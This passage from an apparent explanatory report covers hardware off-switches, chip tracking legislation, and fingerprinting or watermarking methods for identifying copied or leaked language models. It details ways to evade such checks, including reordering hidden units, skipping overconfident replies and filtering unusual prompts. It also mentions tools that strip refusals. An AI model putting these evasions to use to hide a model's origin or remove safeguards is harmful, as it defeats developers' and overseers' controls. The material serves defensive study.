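To stop only one model, the chip would have to recognise it. The manufacturer could supply a list of forbidden files, each identified by a hash, a short number calculated from the whole file. But changing a single weight from 0.7431 to 0.7432 would produce a different hash and leave the model's behaviour almost the same. A list of permitted files would be harder to evade, because the chip could refuse everything else. However, anyone who fine-tuned a model, such as a law firm, would then need approval for every version,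 and somebody would have to review them all, including the harmless ones. Petrie mentions licences for particular weights or workloads only as future work.

Recognising harmful behaviour would be harder still, because the chip would need to work out what text the calculations represented and then judge what the user wanted it for. PromptLock's separate requests would probably look harmless here too. Forzani leaves the judgement to the outside monitor, which can't assess activity that a hostile owner hides from it.

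### Encrypted weights and approved chips

Encryption could let a developer control one model without stopping the chip's other work. The developer would encrypt the weights before distributing them. When a customer wanted to run the model, the chip would prove its identity and configuration to the developer's server, which would send back a decryption key that only that chip could use. The chip would decrypt the weights internally, so the customer would never get a readable copy. If each key expired after a week, the developer could stop the model by not renewing the key.

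Some of the technology already exists. *The Chip Security Act*, published by CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that wants the government to require chip tracking, notes that modern AI chips can prove their configuration to a remote party and that major cloud companies use this feature.

Distributing encrypted weights is not an open release, as Casper and colleagues observed about hardware locking in general. The customer has a file but can't inspect the weights, alter them freely or move them to an unapproved machine, and the developer can withdraw the model at any time. The arrangement is more like a hosted model installed on the customer's premises. A hospital might accept these limits to keep patient records in the building.

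The approved chips would still run every open-weight model already published. If one customer extracted the decrypted weights, anyone could run them without a key.

### Old chips, small models and other manufacturers

Petrie's main goal is to prevent unauthorised use of large numbers of chips (10,000 or more). Running a finished model takes far fewer. A 140-gigabyte model with 70 billion weights fits on two H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. A switch could therefore meet Petrie's goal and still leave a criminal group with all the computing power it needed. The models that CopyCop probably used would run on a gaming computer, which a scheme for data-centre chips wouldn't cover.

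Chips already sold would also keep working. Petrie acknowledges that new hardware takes years to design and make, and longer to replace the old. The paper cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had security blocks from a certain day, older chips would supply only an eighth of the total 30 months later. But most of the older chips would still exist, and a hostile user might need only two of them.

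Many chips are already outside American control. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates that over a million downgraded Nvidia chips have reached China through grey markets since October 2022. It also mentions an allegation that Huawei used front companies to get more than 2 million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Huawei has its own AI processors, and the United States can't make it add an off-switch to them. Foreign customers who feared an American off-switch would have a reason to buy Huawei's processors instead.

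### Attacks on the circuits and the keys

Someone with physical possession of a chip could try to make a block skip its check with a laser or a sudden change in voltage, or edit the circuit with a focused ion beam. Petrie argues that thousands of blocks make this impractical, because the attacker has to succeed thousands of times on every chip, and the circuits are too small for most editing tools. The argument sounds plausible for a group trying to unlock 10,000 chips in secret, but nobody has tested it on real hardware. A state might find a flaw that all the blocks share, so Petrie suggests mixing several designs on each chip.

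The authoriser's private keys are another weak point. Someone who stole a key could issue unlimited licences, and someone who destroyed every copy could permanently disable the chips that depended on it. Extra blocks don't help with either problem, because they all rely on the same key. Petrie suggests keeping backups in several places, requiring several parties to approve each licence, and using different keys for different batches of chips.

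### The Chip Security Act

In 2025 Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who has designed computer chips, told Reuters that he planned a bill to track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from booting. The Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsors, covers only finding diverted chips. It was introduced in the House in May 2025 and received a 42–0 committee vote in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025).

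The bill's supporters mainly want to stop smuggling. CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a June version of the bill, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a reliable way to check whether exported chips have gone to a forbidden destination. Companies could use on-site inspections, formal statements that all the chips are accounted for, or signals from the chips. The requirement would not apply to chips in the United States or to those not meant for AI data centres.

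The signal method measures how long a chip takes to reply to a question from a trusted server. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes a millisecond or less, the chip can't be more than 150 kilometres from the server. A smuggler who delays the reply only makes the chip seem farther away, because no signal can travel faster than light. CAIS Action Fund puts the accuracy at about 50 miles and points to working prototypes on H100s. Knowing a chip's location would not show which model it was running.

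CAIS Action Fund also claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, which overstates the June version. That version doesn't direct the Commerce Secretary to require a kill switch, but it doesn't prohibit manufacturers from adding one or change the Secretary's other export-control powers.

By 4 December 2026 the Act was close to becoming law. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill with minimal changes. Congress had not yet released or passed the final package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before going online.

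### Nvidia's objections and the replies

Even the prospect of such controls has caused Nvidia trouble in China. In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators summoned the company over the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market under US export rules. Fortune (2025) reports that the regulators cited unnamed American experts who supposedly said Nvidia had mature technology to track chips and disable them remotely. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* identifies the regulator as the Cyberspace Administration of China, which demanded documents about the alleged backdoor.

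In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia's chief security officer, Reber, denies that the company's chips have kill switches and argues that they never should. Nvidia's processors also run medical scanners and air-traffic radar, and he thinks a built-in switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US encryption device with a backdoor that let the government read users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the backdoor undermined public trust. Reber also rejects comparisons between kill switches and features that locate or wipe a lost phone, because the phone's owner controls those features.

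CAIS Action Fund replies that location checks need only a software update and can't disable a chip or read its data. It adds that companies would run these checks openly, unlike the Clipper Chip, which was a secret government programme. These are good defences of tracking, but not of an off-switch. Petrie's design meets some of Reber's concerns, since it needn't be secret and no single block controls the whole chip. But whoever held the keys could still stop a hospital's machines, so Nvidia's case against off-switches is much stronger than the industry's case against tracking.

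Eastland reports that Nvidia now requires some foreign cloud customers to use its own tracking software. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays Foster's account of technical talks in which Nvidia representatives said they could of course track the chips. Nvidia's trade association had called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. Nvidia did not confirm Foster's account.

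Some critics also object to tracking because they fear it could lead to more intrusive controls on chips (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Foster's plan for next year suggests that their fear is reasonable.

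## Copied and leaked models that were identified

Tracking a chip doesn't show which model it is running, so investigators have to examine the model itself. The best-known public attempts to identify a model involved leaks and plagiarism rather than hostile use. The evidence in these cases ranges from a chief executive's admission to a disputed statistic.

### miqu-1-70b, a leak the company confirmed

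Around 28 January 2024, an account called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. VentureBeat reported that a link appeared on the message board 4chan the same day, and that users found the model came close to GPT-4 on one test. Some suspected that it belonged to Mistral, a French AI company, because the upload page gave the same prompt format as Mistral's models and "miqu" could be short for "Mistral quantized". Both clues were weak, because anyone can copy a format or choose a name.

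Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the model's origin on 31 January in a post that TechBriefly (2024) reproduces. He wrote that an employee of an early customer had leaked "a quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model", which Mistral had retrained from Llama 2. Mensch was in a position to know and had little reason to invent an embarrassing leak. The model's origin is therefore well established, although the evidence is his statement rather than a published test.

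Mensch didn't describe the watermark or say that anyone had read it from the leaked file. He might have meant a copy mark, the same fingerprint in every copy, or a pattern in the text the model generates. He knew that a customer's employee had leaked the model, which would fit a copy mark, but the customer or the employee could have told Mistral. Even a perfect copy mark would have identified only the customer. Identifying the employee would have required the customer's records or a confession.

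Identifying the model didn't undo the leak, because someone had already published a converted, unquantized version. Mensch appears to have commented on the upload page that the poster "might consider attribution".

### Llama3-V, exposed by its answers

Later in 2024 a small team released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a derivative of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a Chinese model that the team had not properly credited. Members of the public compared the two models' answers, and the team later withdrew Llama3-V.

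Both models were built on Meta's Llama 3, so many of their weights could have been similar even if neither team had copied the other. Convincing evidence had to involve something MiniCPM's developers had added. They had trained their model to read the characters on ancient bamboo slips held at Tsinghua University, using scans they had not published. They reported that Llama3-V could also read the characters and made the same mistakes. Another team could teach a model to read ancient Chinese, but that model would be very unlikely to make the same mistakes by chance.

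This is strong evidence of descent, stronger than the withdrawal, because a team under public pressure might withdraw even a model it hadn't copied. It doesn't show who on the team did the copying.

### Pangu and Qwen, a dispute without a clear answer

Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, on 30 June 2025. Such a model contains several versions of some of its parts and uses only a few of them for each token. On 4 July, an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had made it by upcycling Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, which means duplicating parts of the finished model and training the result further. Upcycling is a cheap way to turn an ordinary model into a mixture-of-experts model.

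The group's evidence appears in a paper by Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*. They calculated the standard deviation of four attention matrices in each layer, a measure of how widely each matrix's weights are spread. This gave four lists per model, with one number for each layer. The correlations between Pangu's lists and Qwen's were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927, where 1 would mean the lists rise and fall together perfectly. Most pairs in a wider comparison of twelve models scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

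The 0.927 figure is a correlation between two lists of 48 numbers, one for each layer of Qwen2.5-14B. It doesn't mean that 93% of the weights match, because each number measures only the spread of the weights in a matrix, and two matrices can have the same spread without sharing a single weight. The paper also reports correlations of up to 0.9 within the Qwen family, and attributes the variation there to models that share training methods. If shared methods alone can produce 0.9, then 0.927 is weak evidence of copying.

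Yoon and colleagues call the chance of such a match arising independently "extremely low", but they don't calculate it. The usual significance test for a correlation only checks whether it differs from zero, and with 48 layers even a correlation of 0.3 would pass. They showed that their method gives high scores to known relatives, including a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba upcycled from a smaller Qwen. That makes their suspicion reasonable, but it doesn't show that only relatives score highly.

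The accusers also pointed to Huawei's published code, which, according to TMTPost (2025), contained the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". This is good evidence that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, but a developer can reuse the code that runs a model without reusing its weights. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that Huawei said it had referred to other open-source code in line with the relevant standards.

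Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) quotes the company's statement that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". This was also only an assertion. Training records or early versions of the weights would have supported it better. HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub, where the group had posted it, but The Decoder reports that an archived copy remains.

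There is therefore good evidence that Huawei reused code, but no proof that it reused weights. Both models' weights are public, so outsiders can run a better test without Huawei's help. Qwen2.5-14B's licence permits commercial reuse with credit, so a positive result would mainly show that Huawei had misdescribed its model.

### Why comparing weights in order can fail

Comparing two models' weights position by position works well for detecting a simple copy. But someone can defeat this test by reordering the model's hidden units, which each combine several inputs into one number and pass it on.

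A simple network might have two inputs, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by its incoming weights, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. The output is the sum of the hidden units' values, each multiplied by its outgoing weight.

| Unit | Incoming weights | Outgoing weight | Value when the inputs are 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---:|---|
| A | 3, 1 | 4 | (3 × 1) + (1 × 2) = 5 |
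| B | −1, 2 | 5 | (−1 × 1) + (2 × 2) = 3 |

The output is (4 × 5) + (5 × 3) = 35. If someone stores unit B before unit A and moves each unit's weights with it, the output becomes (5 × 3) + (4 × 5), which is still 35. The two versions also give the same output for any other input.

But the stored weights have changed from (3, 1, −1, 2, 4, 5) to (−1, 2, 3, 1, 5, 4). No position matches, and the correlation between the two lists is only 0.23. A copier could disguise a model this way without training or loss of quality. Each feed-forward layer of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 has 11,008 such units, so the number of possible orders is practically unlimited.

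### Comparing what reordering leaves unchanged

One solution is to calculate something that doesn't depend on the order. For each input in the small network, multiply the weight going into each unit by the weight coming out of it, then add the results:

- first input: (3 × 4) + (−1 × 5) = 7
- second input: (1 × 4) + (2 × 5) = 14

Swapping the units only changes the order of the addition, so the answers are still 7 and 14.

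HuRef, which Zeng, Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies this principle to whole matrices. It turns the result into an image that people can compare by eye (Xu and Sheng, *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, 2026). It also uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique that lets an owner show that the image came from particular weights without revealing those weights.

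REEF, a method from 2025, compares the models' internal activity instead. An investigator gives both models the same prompts and records the numbers a layer produces for each prompt. In the small network, inputs of 1 and 2 give the units values of (5, 3), while inputs of 2 and 0 give (6, 0). Multiplying the matching values and adding the products gives (5 × 6) + (3 × 0) = 30. The total is still 30 if the units are swapped, since that only changes the order of the sum to (3 × 0) + (5 × 6).

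The investigator can fill a table with such totals for every pair of prompts. If K is one model's table and L is the other's, both adjusted so that their averages are zero, the similarity score is:

similarity = ⟨K, L⟩ / √(⟨K, K⟩ × ⟨L, L⟩)

Here ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two tables. A score of 1 means that both models treat the same prompts as alike, to the same relative degree. The method can compare layers of different sizes because the size of each table depends only on the number of prompts. But two models trained separately on much the same text might also treat the same prompts as alike, so a high score means little until the investigator knows how unrelated models score.

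Xu and Sheng report that HuRef and REEF each identified the correct family for all 48 altered models in their comparison. They chose these models from popular uploads on Hugging Face, and the makers probably weren't trying to hide where the models came from.

### Working out the chance of a coincidence

A similarity score is more useful if it comes with the probability that two unrelated models would match so closely. Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, calculate this by reordering units on purpose. Two models that started from separate random weights have no reason to store their units in matching orders. So the tester makes, say, 999 copies of one model with the units shuffled and measures how similar each copy is to the other model. The probability is then:

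p = (1 + number of shuffled copies at least as similar as the real model) / (1 + number of shuffled copies)

If the unshuffled model is more similar to the other model than all 999 shuffled copies are, the p-value is 1 in 1,000. The researchers tested all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair.

A copier who had already shuffled the units would defeat this test, because the real model would look like one more shuffled copy. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed another version that first pairs the most similar units in the two models. Its probabilities aren't exact, but it works even when the units have been reordered, and it can find copied layers in an otherwise new model. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) presents a method that also calculates a probability. It compares one pair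 of matrices at a time without running either model, so it needs little computing power. Tests like these could be much more informative about Pangu than a correlation between 48 standard deviations.

Another kind of evidence comes from the order of the training data. Language models tend to memorise text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. If a developer shuffled the text at random, an unrelated model would match that order only by chance. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi et al., 2025) tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of two open model families. In all but six cases, an unrelated model would have had about a 1 in 100 million chance, or less, of matching the parent's order so closely.

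This test needs only the probabilities that a model assigns to pieces of text, so it can work without access to the weights. But the developer must have kept a record of the order. In a lawsuit, the other side could reasonably ask for proof that nobody had rearranged the record to create a match.

### Copy marks made by reordering

Developers can also mark copies by reordering their units. In the small network, a developer could send Alice the version with unit A first and Bob the version with unit B first, and both would work equally well. If one leaked, the developer could compare its unit order with the original's to see whose copy it was.

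Luan, Wei and colleagues (2025) explain in *Robust and Efficient Watermarking of Large Language Models Using Error Correction Codes* that a recipient who knows how this method works can remove the mark by reordering the units again, even without seeing the original. If the new order happens to be one that the developer gave to somebody else, the recipient has also forged that person's mark, which takes only a single swap when there are two units.

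The researchers' improved version spreads each recipient's identifier across the model using an error-correcting code, the kind of redundancy that keeps a scratched CD playing. Llama-3.2-1B has 33 places where a developer can set an order. The code can rebuild the identifier from any one of them if the developer can tell that the other 32 are damaged.

Luan and colleagues simulated 2 million removal attempts on each of two models, damaging as many places as the code was designed to tolerate, and recovered the mark every time. The mark also survived heavy quantization and fine-tuning on up to 100 million tokens. The researchers didn't test model merging, which they expect could disrupt the mark.

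Reordering every place removed the mark, but in another 2 million attempts on each model, the result never matched another valid identifier. An informed leaker can therefore prevent the developer from identifying them, but would struggle to frame an innocent recipient this way. These attacks chose new orders at random, and the researchers accept that a more sophisticated attack might do better. A thief could also frame a customer by stealing that customer's copy and leaking it unchanged.

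Removing the mark is also quick. Adding a mark to the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 took about four seconds on a server's ordinary processor, and shuffling every place again is the same sort of operation. But shuffling doesn't hide the model's ancestry, because HuRef's products stay the same and the test by Zhu and colleagues can still match the units. The developer could therefore prove that the leaked model was its own but still not know who leaked it.

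### LineageMark, for models with many contributors

Several teams may work on an open-weight model in turn, each fine-tuning the previous team's version. *LineageMark* (Zhang, Xu and Zhu, 2026) proposes a way for each team to add a mark that survives the later teams' training.

Each contributor has a secret key that selects a set of weights and gives each one a plus or minus sign. Suppose the key selects weights of 0.2, −0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 and gives them the signs plus, minus, minus and plus:

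0.2 + 0.1 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.1

To record a 1, the method needs a total of at least 0.5. It therefore moves each weight by 0.1 in whichever direction raises the total, giving 0.3, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.2:

0.3 + 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.5

A total of −0.5 or below would record a 0. Later training will change each of these weights, but many of the changes should cancel out in the total. The real method also repeats each bit in several parts of the model and takes a weighted vote.

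The researchers tested LineageMark on models with up to 1.3 billion weights from OPT, an older Meta family. They put each model through three rounds of full fine-tuning and added four marks along the way. Every bit of every mark remained readable throughout. In the same test, the share of bits read correctly with an older method, EmMark, often fell to around 50%, the same as guessing.

A verifier accepts a claim if at least 75% of the bits match. In 200 trials with wrong keys, this threshold produced one false match. At that rate, 1,000 wrong keys would produce about five, so a match would be much weaker evidence if an investigator found it by trying a long list of keys. Longer marks should make false matches rarer, and in one test the researchers recovered all 512 bits of a longer mark.

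Very aggressive fine-tuning reduced the share of readable bits to 78%, just above the threshold. The tests did not include reordering units, which could be a more serious problem. LineageMark reads weights at fixed positions, so swapping units would put the wrong weights into its totals. A verifier might be able to restore the order by comparing the model with an earlier version, but Zhang and colleagues designed the method to work without an earlier version.

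LineageMark also doesn't establish when each contributor added a mark, so someone could mark a finished model, redistribute it and claim to have helped make it.

### Fingerprints from refusals

Xu and Sheng's own fingerprint is based on how a model has been trained to refuse harmful requests. They gave each model about 5,000 harmful prompts and 5,000 harmless ones, then calculated the model's average internal activity for each group. At each layer, the difference between the two averages gives a direction called a refusal vector. The fingerprint is the average of these vectors over most of the model's layers. Xu and Sheng score the similarity of two fingerprints by the angle between them, where 1 means they point the same way and a score near zero means they are unrelated.

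Quantized models scored at least 0.97 against their originals. Fine-tuned and merged models varied more, with scores as low as 0.67. Independently trained models scored close to zero. The method assigned all 76 altered models in the main test to the right family.

Many people remove a model's refusals with tools like Heretic. Xu and Sheng tested the fingerprint on two models altered in this way, both derived from Llama 3. They scored 0.47 and 0.50, which is a large drop but still far above the scores of unrelated models. Some of the drop may come from a version mismatch, because the paper's list of original models includes Llama 3.1 but not Llama 3.

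Some similarity probably remains because the fingerprint captures more than refusal. A model that no longer refuses a question about poisons still has to represent poisons differently from recipes to answer it. On this evidence, the fingerprint partly survives the removal of refusals, though two models are too few to establish how reliably.

Xu and Sheng suggest that a score of around 0.5 could show that someone has tampered with a model's safeguards. That seems optimistic, because such a score could also have an innocent explanation. When they compared six Llama descendants with one another, a distilled model, which had learned from another model's answers, scored between 0.53 and 0.63 against four of the others and 0.33 against a pruned one.

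The tests didn't include deliberate attempts to erase the fingerprint, and reordering is also a problem. Suppose a fingerprint is (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) and someone reorders the model's internal numbers so that it becomes (0, 0, 0.8, 0.6). The model still behaves the same way, but the similarity score falls from 1 to 0. An investigator would have to undo the reordering before comparing the fingerprints. HuRef doesn't have this weakness and doesn't depend on refusals, so it looks like the safer choice when someone may have disguised the model.

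### What a match can prove

Similarity between two models' weights doesn't show which came first. One may descend from the other, or both may descend from a third, as Llama3-V and MiniCPM did from Llama 3. To establish which came first, investigators need release dates, training records or a feature that only one developer added. With that evidence and white-box access, they can draw a very strong conclusion about where a model came from.

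The companies or teams behind Llama3-V and Pangu had released the models under their own names, so the main question was whether the models were derived from someone else's. If police seized a server from the CopyCop network and found an altered model on it, a comparison of weights could confirm Recorded Future's view that the network was using a version of Llama 3. But it could not show who had typed the instructions. The police would need other evidence for that, such as the server's login records and the payments for renting it.

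## Secret test questions as fingerprints, and the study that defeated them

A company that sells a copied model as a chat service is unlikely to hand over its weights for comparison, but an investigator can still ask the model questions. The makers of MiniCPM could recognise Llama3-V by its answers because they had happened to teach their own model a very rare skill. Most models have no such skill, so researchers have proposed adding something similar on purpose:

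1. Before release, the developer writes some secret questions and chooses an answer to each that an unrelated model would be unlikely to give.
2. The developer fine-tunes the model until it gives those answers, usually mixing in ordinary examples so that its other behaviour doesn't change.
3. The developer publishes the weights but not the questions.
4. When a suspicious service appears, the developer signs up as a customer, asks the questions and counts the matching answers.

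This is a backdoor, like the trigger phrases that Katz and colleagues tested, but it only makes the model give an odd reply.

### Three ways to choose questions and answers

In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used ten questions that no ordinary customer would type. Each is a jumble of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random vocabulary, labelled as a fingerprint message. The answer to all of them is the Japanese word for hedgehog. Training takes at most 60 examples, and adding the fingerprint to the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 took under a minute on one data-centre chip.

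The researchers then fine-tuned the marked models as users might. One version of the method kept every answer on all 11 models, but it works only if the owner can get the suspect model's weights. Among the versions that need only questions, the simplest kept 32% to 44% of the answers on ten of the models. A version that phrased each question as a dialogue kept all the answers in 11 of 12 tests and 75% in the other.

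*Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (Russinovich, Cai and Salem, 2024) addresses false claims of ownership. A dishonest person could ask somebody else's model ten questions, write down the replies and present them as a secret fingerprint. Chain & Hash makes this harder by calculating each answer from the questions. It hashes each question together with the full list of questions and a list of 256 permitted answers, and the last byte of the hash picks the answer. Changing one question changes the answers to all of them, so a claimant can't just write down what the model already says.

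Russinovich and colleagues also trained their models to give the secret answers regardless of the host's standing instructions. Without this training, telling a model to talk like a pirate defeated the fingerprint on every model they tried. With it, the average probability of the right answer was over 99% for gibberish questions and about 83% for natural ones. In their test of a competing method, Instructional Fingerprinting, they report that the probability fell below 4% when the host merely asked for courteous replies. Many honest businesses give their chatbots similar instructions.

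*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) presents Perinucleus, a method designed to fit far more fingerprints into one model. It picks answers that are sensible but uncommon. It ranks the next tokens by probability, skips the top ones that together account for 80%, and chooses at random from the next three. One secret question is an unfinished sentence about proteins playing "a vital role". Most people would expect "in" next, but the chosen answer begins with "as" and goes on to describe enzymes.

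The original model gives these answers an average probability of 1.4%, so it needs only a fairly small change to produce them. The researchers added 24,576 fingerprints to a Llama model with 8 billion weights without much loss on standard tests. When they paired natural questions with random answers instead, performance dropped sharply after 256 fingerprints.

An owner needs thousands of fingerprints because a host may notice a question and block it, so the owner has to assume that each one works only once. At 16 questions per test, 24,576 fingerprints would last for 1,536 tests. Fingerprints can also identify who leaked a copy if each recipient gets a different set. Several recipients might compare their copies and suppress any answer on which they differ, so the researchers assign each fingerprint to a random selection of recipients. All the conspirators then share some fingerprints, and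 their copies agree on those answers. In an experiment with 2,048 copies, about 500 fingerprints per copy were enough to identify a member of a group of three almost every time.

### How many matching answers are enough

An unrelated model will sometimes give a secret answer by chance. Suppose the owner asks 16 questions and an unrelated model has a 1% chance of matching on each. The probability of exactly j matches is:

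P(j) = C(16, j) × 0.01^j × 0.99^(16 − j)

Here C(16, j) is the number of ways to choose j questions out of 16.

| Matching answers | Probability for an unrelated model |
|---|---:|
| 0 | 85.15% |
| 1 | 13.76% |
| 2 | 1.04% |
| 3 or more | 0.05% |

An owner who requires three matches will therefore wrongly accuse an unrelated model about 1 time in 2,000. Requiring only two would raise this to about 1 in 90. As with LineageMark's keys, a match found by searching thousands of services would be weaker evidence.

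With this threshold, the test can also identify a copy after fine-tuning has weakened its fingerprint. If the chance of each secret answer fell to 40%, the copy would still give at least three about 98% of the time.

Chain & Hash uses ten questions and requires two matching answers. Based on tests of unmarked models, Russinovich and colleagues assume a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false match on each question, which gives an overall false-match rate of about 4.5 in 100,000. That rate applies to questions fixed in advance. A dishonest claimant could keep changing the questions until a set passed, which at that rate would take about 22,000 sets on average, few enough for a computer to try. The researchers call forgery infeasible, which is right if all ten answers must match, but their rule requires only two. Requiring more matches would make forgery harder, as would a dated record proving that the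 owner chose the questions before releasing the model.

Perinucleus answers are more plausible, so chance matches are a bigger concern. Because the method picks each answer at random from three candidates, a model that knew the candidates could guess correctly a third of the time. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues show that the probability of more than m matches on M questions is then at most:

exp(−(2 / M) × (m − M / 3)²)

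For a threshold of 60 out of 100, that is less than one in a million. Most unmarked models they tested gave the chosen answers a probability well below 10%, so the real rate should be lower still. All these calculations treat the questions as independent, but several questions on the same obscure subject might not be.

### Questions that work without changing the model

A developer can also search for strange inputs to which a model already gives a distinctive reply. Nasery and colleagues, in the same 2025 study that discusses Llama3-V, describe two such methods:

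- ProFLingo looks for a string of characters to put before a common-sense question so that the model gets it wrong, for instance by answering that the sun rises in the north.
- RoFL starts with random characters and records the model's reply. It then adjusts the characters until the original model and some of its fine-tuned descendants all give that reply.

These methods can't damage a model, because they don't change its weights. They also work after release, because anyone can download an open-weight model and search for such questions. By then, it is too late to train a secret answer into the copies people already have.

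### A host that tries to avoid detection

Most of the tests so far measure whether a fingerprint survives what ordinary users do to a model. Nasery and colleagues tested whether fingerprints survive when the host is actively trying to avoid detection. They attacked ten methods, including Perinucleus, which three of the five researchers had worked on.

In the study's threat model, the host has a complete copy of the marked model and sells access to it. The host knows which fingerprinting method the owner used and can inspect or change the weights, but doesn't know the secret questions. The owner can only send questions and read replies. The host has to keep the service good enough for paying customers and has no other model of equal quality. This last condition rules out having an equally good second model rewrite every reply, but a host with one would have little reason to use the stolen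 model.

The researchers used Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models in two sizes, roughly 1 billion and 8 billion weights, and generally tested 16 or 128 fingerprints at a time. The evasion rate is the share of secret questions that no longer produce a recognised answer. They measured usefulness as average performance on four benchmarks (following instructions, school mathematics, graduate-level science and trivia), compared with the same model before the attack.

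They found four weaknesses, and five of the ten methods have more than one.

The owner checks the model's reply for an exact word or phrase. The host runs the program that picks each word of the reply and can set it to skip the model's first choice. A different opening can be enough to prevent an exact match. The owner can instead accept the answer anywhere in the reply or look for a single keyword, but looser rules make accidental matches more likely.

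**Overconfidence.** Interfering with every reply would make the service worse, particularly for trivia questions that need a short factual answer. But a model usually assigns a much higher probability to a memorised answer than to an ordinary one, and the host can see these probabilities. The host can therefore interfere mainly with replies whose probability is unusually high.

**Strange questions.** The inputs that ProFLingo and RoFL find look like gibberish. Even a small language model assigns them low probability, and this score separated RoFL's questions almost perfectly from a collection of real chatbot messages. The host can refuse to answer such improbable messages, and hardly any real customers will notice.

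**Shared patterns.** If many secret answers have something in common, the host may be able to find it without knowing any of the questions. Domain-specific watermarks have this weakness. They make a model favour certain words in a statistical pattern when it answers on one subject, such as medicine. The pattern leaked into other subjects, and the researchers could detect it in about 35% of the texts they generated from common English words, so a host could learn part of it and counteract it.

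### Results for the ten methods

Three of the other methods teach the model associations that look more natural. Implicit Fingerprints pairs ordinary questions with longer, related answers. FPEdit makes a small edit to the weights so that the model answers one short phrase with another, such as "ML CONFERENCE" with "NeurIPS", a real conference. *EditMF* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) teaches the model invented facts about authors, novels and their protagonists. Like RoFL, MergePrint searches for a strange question. It then trains the model to give the answer in a way that survives merging with other models.

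| Method | Weaknesses | Evasion rate |
|---|---|---:|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | All four | 100% |
| Chain & Hash | Exact answers, overconfidence | 100% |
| Perinucleus | Exact answers, overconfidence, shared patterns | 100% |
| Implicit Fingerprints | Exact answers, overconfidence | 100% |
| FPEdit | Exact answers | 100% |
| MergePrint | Exact answers, overconfidence, strange questions | 100% |
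| ProFLingo | Strange questions | 100% |
| RoFL | Strange questions | 100% |
| EditMF | Exact answers | 94% |
| Domain-specific watermarks | Shared patterns | 65% |

The attacks on Instructional Fingerprinting and Perinucleus reduced the model's usefulness by less than 5%, and filtering out strange questions barely reduced it. This is a very bad result for methods that their developers had described as robust.

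The attacks did not bypass all ten methods completely, although the paper's abstract claims they did. The table shows the best results for the host, and some fingerprints were harder to evade when the owner used a looser rule. If the owner accepted the answer anywhere in the reply, evasion fell to 95% for Chain & Hash and about 90% for FPEdit, where the attack also reduced the model's usefulness by nearly 10%. When the owner could ask each EditMF question in four wordings, evasion was still close to 95% on a small Qwen model but only about 70% on a Llama model. The attack on domain-specific watermarks reached 65% evasion while keeping about 90% of normal usefulness.

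A host that evades most fingerprints can also still be caught, because the owner doesn't need every answer. The 95% evasion rate for Chain & Hash comes from a test with 128 fingerprints, so the model still gave about six secret answers. If an unrelated model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching on each question, it will give three or more matches only about 3 times in 10,000, so six would be strong evidence. With the usual ten questions, however, a host that suppressed 95% of the answers would give fewer than two matches about 91% of the time.

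This calculation slightly favors the owner, because the looser rule makes chance matches more common. One secret answer was the word "Every", which could appear in almost any reply. The owner would have to measure how often unrelated models match under the same rule. Asking more questions doesn't help against a 100% evasion rate, though.

### Too conspicuous or too easily forgotten

An obvious response to the overconfidence problem is to train the secret answers in less firmly. Suppose a developer trains one answer until the model gives it a probability of 99%, and another only until it reaches 55%. Later fine-tuning happens to cut the odds of both to a tenth of what they were:

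- the 99% answer has odds of 99 to 1, which fall to 9.9 to 1, or about 91%;
- the 55% answer has odds of about 1.22 to 1, which fall to 0.122 to 1, or about 11%.

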